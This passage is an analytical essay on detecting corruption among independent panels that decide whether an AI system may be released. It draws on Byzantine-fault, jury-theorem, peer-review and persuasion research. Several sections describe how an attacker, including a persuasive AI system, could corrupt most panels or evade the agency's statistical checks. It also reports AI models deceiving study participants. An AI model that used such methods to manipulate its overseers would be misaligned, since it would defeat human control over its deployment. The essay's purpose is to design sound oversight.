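*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies AI systems that learn by pursuing a reward signal which may be false. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If the robot can learn about the shower only while standing in it, nothing will contradict the false reading. But it can compare reports if it can also learn about the shower from elsewhere, for instance by asking someone in the kitchen.

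Suppose at most q of the places from which a robot observes are corrupted. Everitt and colleagues prove that the robot can learn the true reward of every situation if it can observe each one either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places. The main step is that if there are more than 2q reports and at most q are false, the true reports outnumber the false ones. Since the true reports all agree, the majority is right. Guarding against one corrupted observer therefore takes three observers, and guarding against two takes five. Two observers are enough if they agree and at most one can be corrupted, because their shared answer could be wrong only if both were corrupted.

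Without the limit q, the robot cannot distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every report is corrupted in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues show this by taking any set of true rewards, reversing it, and changing the corruption so that the robot observes the same rewards as before. For the same reason, counting the groups' verdicts cannot rule out a common cause of corruption.

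The guarantee also requires every clean observer to report the exact truth. That is reasonable for working sensors, which the theorem is about, but Everitt and colleagues think human misjudgement is probably better analysed under other assumptions. Ignoring this caution would make the majority seem more reliable than it is. Suppose one of three groups is corrupted and the other two are each right 80% of the time. The majority is then right only when both clean groups are, which happens 64% of the time. The agency would do better to ask one clean group, if it knew which one was clean. With still only one group corrupted, it would need five groups for the majority to be right 82% of the time.

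One safe observer would replace any number of doubtful ones. A reference group kept away from AI is meant to be that observer, but isolation alone does not make its judgment safe in the theorem's sense.

### When the parties have to rely on one another's reports

The robot sees every report for itself. The problem is harder when several people must agree on what was reported and some of them may lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, describe it with generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends each lieutenant an order. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent. A traitor may tell different people different things.

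Three generals, one of them a traitor, cannot ensure both that a loyal lieutenant obeys a loyal commander and that two loyal lieutenants do the same thing. Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, and the second lieutenant, a traitor, tells the first that his own order was to retreat. The first must attack, because his commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and he tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second truthfully reports his order to the first, who has now heard the same messages as before and so attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant retreats, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently.

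A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what he heard from the commander, and each follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, a lying lieutenant is outvoted. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same choice. More than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal, so m traitors require a total of at least 3m + 1 generals. This limit does not apply if the generals can send signed messages that nobody can forge or alter, because a commander who gives contradictory orders then leaves proof of it.

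The two-thirds rule does not apply directly to sealed groups, because they do not pass on one another's verdicts, but it would apply to observers. If the agency distrusted any single observer and appointed three, each hearing from the groups separately and by word of mouth, one corrupt observer could keep the two honest ones from agreeing on what a group had concluded. With four observers, the three honest ones could still agree. It would be cheaper to keep three observers and have every group sign its written verdict and give each observer a copy.

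Lamport and colleagues also note that majority voting among computers assumes every working computer produces the same output from the same input. Two sound panels given the same file may disagree. If the input itself is false, the paper's method can ensure only that every working computer uses the same false input. Lamport and colleagues argue that a few traitors can sway a vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. An agency should hesitate to accept that reasoning, because sound groups might divide evenly over a system when the evidence is hard to read, even though one of the two answers would be a disaster.

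### When unanimity should lower confidence

Adding groups makes unanimity less reassuring. Suppose the agency in the worked example convenes ten groups that are right 80% of the time, with the same prior odds, and all ten agree. Ten clean groups would all agree only about one time in nine, so the chance that a common cause has corrupted them all rises to 34%. With twenty groups, it would be 83%. If clean groups are right 98% of the time, the chance with twenty groups is only about 8%, because clean groups that reliable would often be unanimous.

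Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues study the general effect in *Too good to be true* (2016). Their main example is a police identity parade, in which witnesses are asked to pick out a criminal from a line of people. They start with a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty. Based on an earlier experiment, they assume that a witness fails to pick a guilty suspect 48% of the time and picks an innocent suspect 13.3% of the time. They then add a small chance that the parade is biased, for example because the police surrounded the suspect with people who look nothing like the description. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

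If one identity parade in a hundred is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% when three witnesses agree, then falls to about 88% with five unanimous witnesses and 59% with ten. Even if only one parade in ten thousand is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Ten witnesses with ordinary memories would rarely all pick the same man, even if he were guilty, so their agreement suggests that the parade was biased.

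Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges in most capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge found him guilty. The rule makes sense in the researchers' model, but they admit that they chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily and that judges who talk to one another are not independent.

The falling curve assumes that the parade is equally likely to be biased whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, so as signs of bias build up, the probability of guilt drifts back to 50%. That assumption may not suit AI companies, because a company with a dangerous system has more reason to manipulate a panel than a company with a safe one. If companies behave that way, signs of manipulation are themselves evidence that the system is dangerous, and a suspiciously unanimous "yes" could leave the agency less willing to release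 the system than it was at the start. However, if a biased process's results still depend slightly on the truth, confidence falls for a while and then rises again as the evidence builds up.

Unanimity can also be more convincing when the groups agree on something more specific than "yes" or "no". *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, considers two independent witnesses who clear a defendant with the same unusual story. One such witness might seem to be lying, but two liars would seldom make up the same odd story separately, so each witness makes the other more believable. The paper recommends assessing the two testimonies together, by comparing how likely both would be if the defendant were guilty with how likely both would be if he were not.

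An agency could apply the same reasoning to the groups' written reasons. If three groups each object to the same obscure test on page 600 of the file, it is unlikely that they all made the same mistake independently. They may well have found a real fault, but someone drawing every group's attention to that page would explain the agreement equally well. The agency should check whether anything the groups shared pointed them to that page, and it can have the test rerun.

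### Groups that read the same file

Even a file that nobody has slanted can act as a common cause. The Condorcet jury theorem holds that if jurors vote independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. If groups are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority of three groups is right in 90% of cases, and the majority of eleven in 99%. The survey chapter *Jury Theorems* calls the theorem's independence assumption highly problematic.

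*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) explains why juries usually violate Condorcet's independence assumption. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene. Every juror sees the hair and naturally concludes that the person is guilty, so adding more jurors will not help. Or suppose an onlooker knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. She should expect the eleventh to do the same, because ten wrong votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. If the votes were independent in Condorcet's sense, she could infer nothing about the eleventh vote from the first ten.

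In Dietrich and List's model, the truth influences the votes only through the evidence. They imagine an ideal reader, who doesn't know the truth but interprets the evidence as well as anyone could. Given the evidence, jurors vote independently, and each is more likely than not to vote as the ideal reader would. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader. The majority's chance of being right approaches, but cannot exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

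Suppose the agency's file would mislead even an ideal reader in one case out of ten, and each group reads it as an ideal reader would 80% of the time. The majority is then correct in 82% of cases with three groups and 89% with eleven, and could not exceed 90% even with a thousand. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, even unanimity among the thousand would leave the agency only 90% confident, so a rule requiring 95% confidence would never allow a release.

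A manipulator could do worse damage by attacking the assumption that most groups read the file well. He could supply a file that a perfect reader would see through but most people would misread. If each group has a 40% chance of reading such a file correctly, the majority of three groups is right 35% of the time and the majority of eleven 25%, so adding groups makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) later reached the more hopeful conclusion that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. That conclusion holds only under their premises, which an agency could not count on when someone has written the file to deceive.

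The remedy is to give the groups separate evidence. If different laboratories tested the system and each group saw only one laboratory's results, a single misleading report could not mislead them all. But sound groups would then disagree more often, so a split would be weaker evidence of corruption. An agency with four groups could compromise by giving one file to two of them and an independently prepared file to the other two. A disagreement within a pair would suggest that one of its groups had been corrupted, and a disagreement between the pairs would be a reason to doubt one of the files. The agency would still need other evidence to tell which group in a divided pair was corrupted.

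### A few answers from a trusted judge

So far a majority has been useful only when most groups were clean. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show that a clean majority isn't always necessary. They consider a manager who asks many people to rate many items and wants to find the best ones, as in an online course where students grade one another's work. Only some of the raters are reliable. The rest may collude, and they may know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The manager can also rate a few items personally.

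When fewer than half the raters are reliable, the manager still has to rate some items personally, because the dishonest raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores but attach the scores to different items. The manager would then see two or more internally consistent camps and couldn't tell which was honest. Rating a few randomly chosen items shows which camp to believe. If a quarter of the raters are reliable and roughly agree with one another, at most four separate camps can be that large, so the manager has few to check. The actual method is more complicated, because each rater sees only a small share of the items and two raters may have none in common.

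The number of ratings that the manager must supply does not grow with the number of raters or items, but it can still be large. Let α be the fraction of reliable raters, β the fraction of items the manager wants to select, and ε the loss in average quality that the manager will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the manager must supply about 1/(βε²) ratings and each rater about 1/(βα³ε⁴). If a quarter of the raters are reliable and the manager wants the best tenth of the items and accepts a loss of 0.1, these formulas give about a thousand ratings from the manager and more than six million from each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the figure for raters is probably higher than necessary. As it stands, their theorem shows that a small amount of trusted judgment can in principle make up for a mostly corrupt crowd, but it can't be used to set the number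 of cases a panel should decide.

An agency could use the idea on a smaller scale by giving every group a batch of past cases along with the live one. Once all the verdicts were in, a trusted expert would decide a few randomly chosen past cases. Waiting matters because a group that knew which cases the expert would check could behave well on those alone. Unlike in a test with seeded items, the agency doesn't need to know any answers in advance.

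The method tolerates more human error than a simple majority rule. A reliable rater's score for an item may match the manager's only three times in five, provided the errors are independent and the scores, on average, put the items in roughly the same order. But a sound group that weighs risks differently from the expert might order the cases differently, and the method would class it with the liars. A manipulator could also exploit the fact that the method guarantees only average quality over many items, which a single bad choice among thousands hardly affects. A company that cares about one release decision could leave a group's judgment intact on every past case and corrupt it only on that decision.

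### Attackers who know how the agency counts

Unlike an identity parade, a manipulator can change his behaviour in response to the statistics used to detect him. If the agency distrusts whichever group disagrees with the other two, he has a reason to corrupt two groups out of three, so that the sound one looks suspicious. The prior odds in the worked example left this possibility out. Suppose the agency gives it a 2% chance, taken from the 90% for no corruption, and that clean groups are right 98% of the time. After a split, the chance that the odd group is the only sound one rises to 16%, and the chance that it is the corrupted one is 40%. An agency that dismissed the odd group without investigating would run a serious risk of siding with the manipulator.

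If the agency adopted the Sanhedrin's rule and distrusted unanimity, a corrupter could leave one group alone or have one of his groups dissent on purpose. With many groups, he could copy the ordinary disagreement rate once the agency had published it. He would give up a vote or two and keep his majority. Keeping the rule secret would make this harder, but the public might reasonably object to a verdict if they could not inspect how the votes were counted.

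The attacker also chooses how many groups to attack, so the agency cannot treat the limit q as fixed. It can only try to make each further group harder to reach. This may work against a human briber, since five groups of six contain thirty people to find and pay. But an AI system that has learned to write a persuasive summary can show it to five groups almost as easily as to one. In that case, the agency should put more of its prior suspicion on a common cause, where comparing verdicts helps least, and work harder to keep the groups' files, advisers and suppliers separate.

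## How often separate groups disagree when nobody has manipulated them

The calculations so far use invented figures for the ordinary disagreement rate, and an agency would need real ones. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for sealed panels that decide whether to release an AI system, but researchers have compared separate groups' answers to the same question in other settings. Some ran controlled experiments, which help explain why unmanipulated groups disagree. Others had two panels from a working institution judge the same cases, which gives a rate that an agency could at least use as a stand-in.

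### How early chance separates similar groups

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. They ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 visitors in all. They randomly assigned each visitor either to an independent group, whose members saw only the names of bands and songs, or to one of eight "worlds", whose members also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Each world had about 700 people, and its download counts started at zero.

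People were assigned to the worlds at random, so each world had much the same mix of tastes, yet the worlds produced different hits. Salganik and colleagues found that a song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The differences between worlds grew in the second run, when the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. Quality still had some effect, since the songs that did best in the independent group never did very badly elsewhere and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

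Choosing a free song takes little thought, and half the visitors listened to no more than one. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments on political opinions with 4,581 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each experiment had ten worlds. In one experiment, 2,271 people said whether they agreed with 20 statements about unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers. The researchers had picked statements on which people had few settled opinions. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree. Participants in the other two saw nothing about earlier answers.

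In the two worlds without this information, the parties did not differ significantly on any statement. In the other eight they often divided, but on 13 of the 20 statements, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. When Macy and colleagues compared these eight worlds in pairs, the parties had swapped sides in 49% of the comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

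The people who answered first had a large effect, though they knew no more than anyone else. The gap between the parties among the first ten people correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who came later. The answers from the two uninfluenced worlds predicted the later results less well. The paper reports that correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another.

The influenced worlds also developed what looked like party platforms. In one of them, most Republicans supported statements about great books, obedience and petrol engines, while most Democrats supported statements about robot lawyers, licensed jurors and group loyalty. These combinations seldom carried over to other worlds. On average, the correlations between answers to pairs of statements in one world explained only 3% of the variation in those correlations in another. An investigator who saw only one of these worlds might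 think someone had planned the pattern.

In the other experiment, 2,310 people completed two tasks before giving their own opinions. They chose the most likely explanation for their party's position, then predicted which party would be more likely to agree, with a $100 prize at stake. Macy and colleagues had expected these tasks to strengthen the influence of earlier participants, but the tasks weakened it. The uninfluenced worlds now predicted the results better (a correlation of 0.69) than the first ten people did (0.42). The researchers think the tasks probably drew people's attention to the statement itself. This gives some support to the rule that panel members should write down their reasons before any discussion, although the experiment involved no discussion.

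The same kind of luck could affect a panel whose members speak in turn. Suppose each of a panel's five members, judging alone, would favour release with probability 0.8. If everyone follows whoever speaks first, two such panels will reach opposite verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). If the members vote privately and the majority decides, the panels will differ only 11% of the time.

### When a lucky lead lasts

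Later participants can sometimes correct an early accident. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three experiments with separate worlds, including the political one, to find out when. In their model, people choose between two options one after another, with information about earlier choices. The outcome depends largely on two quantities. The appeal gap, g, is how much more often people choose the better-liked option when both have been chosen equally often so far. The marginal majority effect, M, is how much more often people choose an option when it is just ahead than when it is just behind.

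Suppose that 55% of people choose the better-liked option and 45% the other when the two are level, so g is 0.1, and that M is 0.2. The less-liked option then attracts 35% of newcomers when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. If luck puts it ahead, newcomers will tend to keep it there. If g were 0.3, it would attract only 45% of newcomers even while just ahead, so its lead would tend to disappear.

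Gelastopoulos and colleagues prove that the less-liked option can stay ahead permanently whenever M is larger than g. The probability that it does so is at least

2(M − g)(1 − g) / [(1 − g)(1 − g + M) + 2M],

which is about 13% for the first pair of figures.

The three experiments fit this account fairly well. The less-liked option finished ahead in at least one world for 28 of the 29 questions where M exceeded g, but seldom for the others. This happened for 19 of the 20 political statements, where it meant that the party less inclined to agree became the more likely to agree. It also happened for 13 of 30 factual questions, such as geometry puzzles, but for none of the seven questions that were mainly about taste. Each taste question ran in only two worlds, so a reversal by luck was less likely. However, in one of the two worlds the researchers had given the less-liked option a false head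 start of about 110 votes to 10, and it still lost.

Separate panels should agree more often when one answer has a much stronger case than the others. When the case is close, they may reach different answers because different people happened to speak first. This can happen even when the question is factual.

### Differences in who belongs to each group

Groups can also differ because of who is in them. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) studied 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities disagreed more than before. Within each group, opinions had become more alike.

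The researchers had only let like-minded people talk. Yet members moved away from their earlier views, grew more united and ended up further from the other groups, as they might have after successful manipulation. An organiser can also create a difference between groups on purpose, as US officials did in the 1976 Team B exercise by choosing outside experts with a darker view of the Soviet Union.

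Drawing members by lot removes most of this problem, but small panels can still turn out lopsided. Suppose half of the agency's pool of twenty-four people lean towards caution and half towards release. If the agency draws four panels of six by lot, there is a 43% chance that at least one panel will have five or six members who lean the same way. The agency could avoid this by using the prior records to put three people of each kind, chosen by lot, on every panel.

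A balanced panel may still hear an unbalanced discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied three large online events where organisers gave participants briefings with arguments for and against each proposal, then randomly assigned them to small rooms, typically of 5 to 12 people. For one event, with 617 participants in 116 groups, the researchers used an AI model to label 6,232 statements from the discussions. Groups whose members voiced more support for a proposal moved further towards it, even after the researchers controlled for members' initial views. This link was stronger when speakers justified their positions well, but not when their arguments were new. It also held, somewhat more weakly, for people who had said nothing on the topic.

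These data cannot prove that discussion caused the change in views. If it did, two similar groups could end up with different views because one included a persuasive supporter and the other a persuasive opponent. Both groups might have changed their views entirely honestly, since each would have heard good arguments that the other missed.

For the other two events, Goyal and colleagues could compare people who deliberated with people who only answered the same survey twice. The ranking of people by how strongly they held an opinion changed more among those who deliberated, on 97% of the questions at one event and 93% at the other. Deliberation brought opinions closer together on some issues and spread them out on others. The answers of people who didn't deliberate also changed, and consistently moved closer together. An agency that compares members with their prior records should expect opinions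 to change a little even when nobody has tried to influence them.

Discussion can also push separate groups in the same direction. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied how more than 500 mock juries, made up of over 3,000 citizens, decided how much money to award. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median amount their members had favoured before talking. The researchers attribute this to arguments for higher awards having an advantage in discussion. Similarly, if talking about danger made everyone on the agency's four panels more cautious, all four could become stricter than their prior records, and someone might wrongly suspect that a common cause had corrupted them.

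### Two committees for the same paper

These experiments show how sound groups come to differ, but an agency also needs to know how often they do. The best figures come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference where committees of volunteers decide which submitted papers to accept. In 2014 the two people in charge of the selection, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. Before seeing the results, Cortes had guessed 25% and Lawrence 20%, which is weak evidence that experienced organisers can estimate such a rate fairly well.

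Their successors repeated the experiment in 2021 on a larger scale. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* that 882 papers went to two committees, neither of which knew the other existed. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. The 23% slightly understates disagreement, because it counts as agreement 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the disagreement rate is 27%.

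When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, but when one rejected a paper, the other accepted it only 15% of the time. If the agency's panels behaved similarly and usually refused release, a second panel would be much more likely to disagree with an approval than with a refusal.

For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, yet the two reached opposite decisions. Two unanimous panels of six can therefore disagree without interference, although an observer might well conclude that someone had interfered with one of them.

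Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people who had overseen the disputed papers what had gone wrong, and got answers about 99 of them. In 48% of the answers, respondents said the paper was borderline and the committees had not really disagreed. In another 45%, they thought their own committee had been right, and in 7%, the other committee. Some disagreements were about the value of a contribution, while in others one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

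Committees had also marked decisions that could easily have gone the other way. When the organisers counted these close decisions as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. An agency could likewise ask each panel how close its decision was. A split between two hesitant panels should worry the agency much less than a split between two confident ones.

Comparing the groups' reasons can settle some of the remaining cases. The organisers usually accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers because of such flaws. For two more papers, the committees couldn't agree on whether a flaw was fatal, and the organisers accepted them on conditions that both committees had set.

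Much of the disagreement seems to come from honest differences of opinion. Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper (1.27). About half of the variation left after correcting for leniency came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

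The experiments have two weaknesses as a measure of how often clean groups disagree. Some authors put much more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper, so the committees did not always see the same material. For 50 papers in 2021, the authors replied only to the committee that had given the higher average score. The organisers also did not set out to check that every reviewer was honest. If a few reviewers were favouring friends, the measured rate partly reflects corruption. An agency that measured the rate on its own past panels would have the same problem.

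### Two citizens' juries on explainable AI

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries, which are a closer comparison for public policy questions than conference papers are, though a much smaller one. The researchers held one jury in Manchester and one in Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members, selected by the organisers to resemble the English population, and sat for five days. Both followed the same programme, heard the same presentations and had the same two facilitators.

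The jurors had to weigh accuracy against explanation when choosing between three AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and making decisions about offenders. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain its decisions. System B was as accurate as the expert and could partly explain its decisions. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

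The two juries voted in much the same way in three of the four scenarios. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose system C in the stroke scenario and 33 chose it in the kidney scenario. Jurors were more divided on criminal justice, with 15 votes for A, 13 for B and 8 for C, but the two cities split similarly. The juries disagreed about job applicants. Manchester's votes were spread equally across the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B.

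If all the jurors had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that wide on a given question only about 2% of the time. But jurors who have discussed a question together for days do not vote independently, so a remark that impressed the jurors in one group could explain the gap. The jurors also came from different cities and were not randomly assigned to groups.

The juries divided on one of four questions, and four questions are too few to give a reliable rate. The juries do suggest that separate groups of ordinary people can agree about some questions of value when they hear the same evidence. On the stroke and kidney questions, most jurors thought a correct decision mattered far more than an explanation, and the two juries reached that view independently.

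### The measured rates in the three-group example

The NeurIPS experiments compared two committees, whereas the earlier example had three groups. When three groups split two against one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so three groups split 1.5 times as often as a single pair disagrees. If clean pairs disagree 23% of the time, three clean groups will split about 35% of the time.

A split then raises the chance that one group is corrupted from 5% to about 14%, by the same calculation as before. The table repeats the calculation for other measured rates, keeping the prior odds and the assumption that a corrupted group always answers wrongly.

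| Source of the rate | Clean pairs disagree | Three clean groups split | Chance that one is corrupted, after a split |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021, near misses counted as agreement | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| NeurIPS 2021, all duplicated papers | 23% | 35% | 14% |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 26% | 39% | 12% |
| Political worlds that saw earlier answers | 49% | 74% | 6% |

At any of these rates, the agency would still believe after a split that its groups are probably uncorrupted. Agreement is also weak evidence of corruption. At the 23% rate, the chance that a common cause has corrupted all three groups rises only from 5% to about 8% when they agree.

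An average disagreement rate can also be misleading, because it mixes easy cases with hard ones. Suppose clean pairs would disagree about a very clear case only 5% of the time. A split on that case would raise the chance of one corrupted group to 43%. But if the case were so close that each clean group was equally likely to reach either verdict, three groups would split 75% of the time whether or not one of them was corrupted, so a split would be no evidence of corruption. The agency should therefore try to judge how hard its case is before it sees any verdicts, because a split will make any case look hard.

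### Why conference decisions are only a rough guide

It is difficult to say whether a panel on AI release would disagree more or less often than a conference committee. Reviewers at NeurIPS work in the same field, fill in the same form and mostly know what a good paper looks like. People who decide how much danger the public should accept for a useful product have no such form, and some will disagree about what counts as a good reason.

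Beygelzimer and colleagues also report how often reviewers flagged papers for a separate ethics review, which is closer to a moral judgment. Among the duplicated papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper. The organisers attributed the disagreement to uncertainty about which papers to flag, so clearer instructions might have reduced it. Flagging a paper was also only a request for further review, not a verdict that the work was wrong.

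The ethics flags show another danger in borrowing a rate. The two committees disagreed about fewer than 5% of papers because both left most papers unflagged. A very selective conference would have the same problem. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that its committees wanted to highlight, one committee would have chosen 29 papers and the other 25, with 3 in common. They would have disagreed about fewer than 6% of all papers, yet done only 8% better than random choice. An agency whose panels nearly always refuse release would also see few splits, and could mistake the panels' habit of refusing for agreement about individual cases.

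A conference also has to reject most of the papers it receives, and many fall close to the line. An agency has no such quota, and its cases might be mostly clear, or it might convene four panels only for cases that were too difficult for one. Strategic questions, such as whether to delay a system when a rival may release a similar one, are also difficult because the right answer depends on what other people will do. Panels can't find that in a file, so separate panels may make different reasonable guesses.

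High agreement would not prove that the panels were right, either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by accepting papers according to how many references they contain. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they compared the reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited each paper. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers but did find one among rejected papers, and concluded that the reviewers had been good at recognising poor papers but not at recognising good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, but a conference can at least check its judgments against them. An agency that refuses to release a system, by contrast, may never learn whether the system would have done harm.

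The agency could fix this by measuring the disagreement rate on its own kind of question, but that would take many cases. If pairs of unmanipulated groups really disagree 23% of the time, a trial with twenty cases could easily show anything from 5% to 40%. NeurIPS could measure its rate fairly precisely because it had hundreds of papers and thousands of volunteers. An agency would have to convene many panels on past or invented cases, and hope that people judge them as they would real ones.

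### What lowers ordinary disagreement, and what it costs

A split between groups is more informative when groups that nobody has manipulated disagree less. An agency can start by drawing members by lot from one pool, which prevents the kind of contrast that appeared between Boulder and Colorado Springs. But every panel then shares the pool's blind spots, and anyone who can influence recruitment can influence all the panels together. As with the files, the agency could recruit two pools separately and draw two panels from each, so that a difference between the pools would cast doubt on the recruitment.

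Shared material should also reduce disagreement, though the two NeurIPS committees read the same papers and still disagreed about a quarter of the time. But any slant in that material can bias every panel in the same direction, and so can people who work with all the panels. The two facilitators of the English juries, for example, could have moved both juries by favouring one answer. To guard against this sort of bias, van der Veer and colleagues had three independent overseers examine all the materials, and the people who designed and ran the juries did not analyse what the jurors had said. An agency could also give each panel its own facilitator, though it should then expect the panels to differ somewhat more.

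Narrow questions help most when there is something definite to find. Two committees that disagree about whether a proof is correct can check it line by line, but they may never agree on whether the result is interesting. Whoever writes a narrow question also decides what the panels will leave out. If the agency asks only how often a system gave dangerous help in tests, every panel may fail to mention that the tests didn't cover the system's most worrying use, and comparing their answers would not reveal the omission.

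Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer criteria for scoring papers at their conference but warn against removing the reviewers' own opinions. They argue that if committees are going to make mistakes anyway, some variation may be useful because it can keep one kind of paper from being rejected everywhere. An agency could get some of the benefit of both clear criteria and personal opinion by asking its panels two sets of questions. It would treat a split on the narrow, factual questions as a warning. It would expect the panels to differ on the broad question of whether to release the system, and would read their reasons to find anything the narrow questions had missed.

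## Experiments that compare influenced people with uninfluenced people

Comparing panels would be much easier if the agency knew what each one would have concluded without interference. Nobody can rerun a panel's deliberations, but researchers who study persuasion have a good substitute, which is a reference group that never meets the persuader. They recruit many people, randomly choose which of them will meet the persuader, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. Because the groups are chosen at random, their answers would have been about the same on average without the persuader, so any difference too large to be luck measures his influence.

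### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this method to compare an AI persuader with human persuaders who had money at stake. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some took it alone, while others chatted during the quiz with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader was promoting.

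People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. When a persuader argued for the right answer, people got 82% right with Claude as the persuader and 78% with a person. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people got 55% right with Claude and 62% with a person.

The 180 people who worked alone provide a baseline for these figures. They got 30% of the questions wrong, while the people Claude deceived got 45% wrong, so the deception added about 15 percentage points, or a third of the deceived group's mistakes. The experiment can't identify which mistakes make up that third, because it detects influence on a group and can't show whether a particular person would have made the same mistake working alone.

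AI models differ in how well they persuade. Liu and colleagues ran a second study with another model, DeepSeek v3. Quiz takers followed its advice 63% of the time, compared with 59% for the human persuaders in the first study, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was still significantly better than the human persuaders at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is weaker than the first one because participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

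### How far AI persuaders move opinions

Many of a panel's questions, unlike quiz questions, have no right answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on British policy questions, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about something unrelated to politics. The last group was the control, which let the researchers account for any effect of chatting with an AI or answering the same question twice.

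The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. After the first experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table gives each group's effect compared with the reference group, in points on the 100-point scale, and how much further the AI moved people.

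| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points on average. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did.

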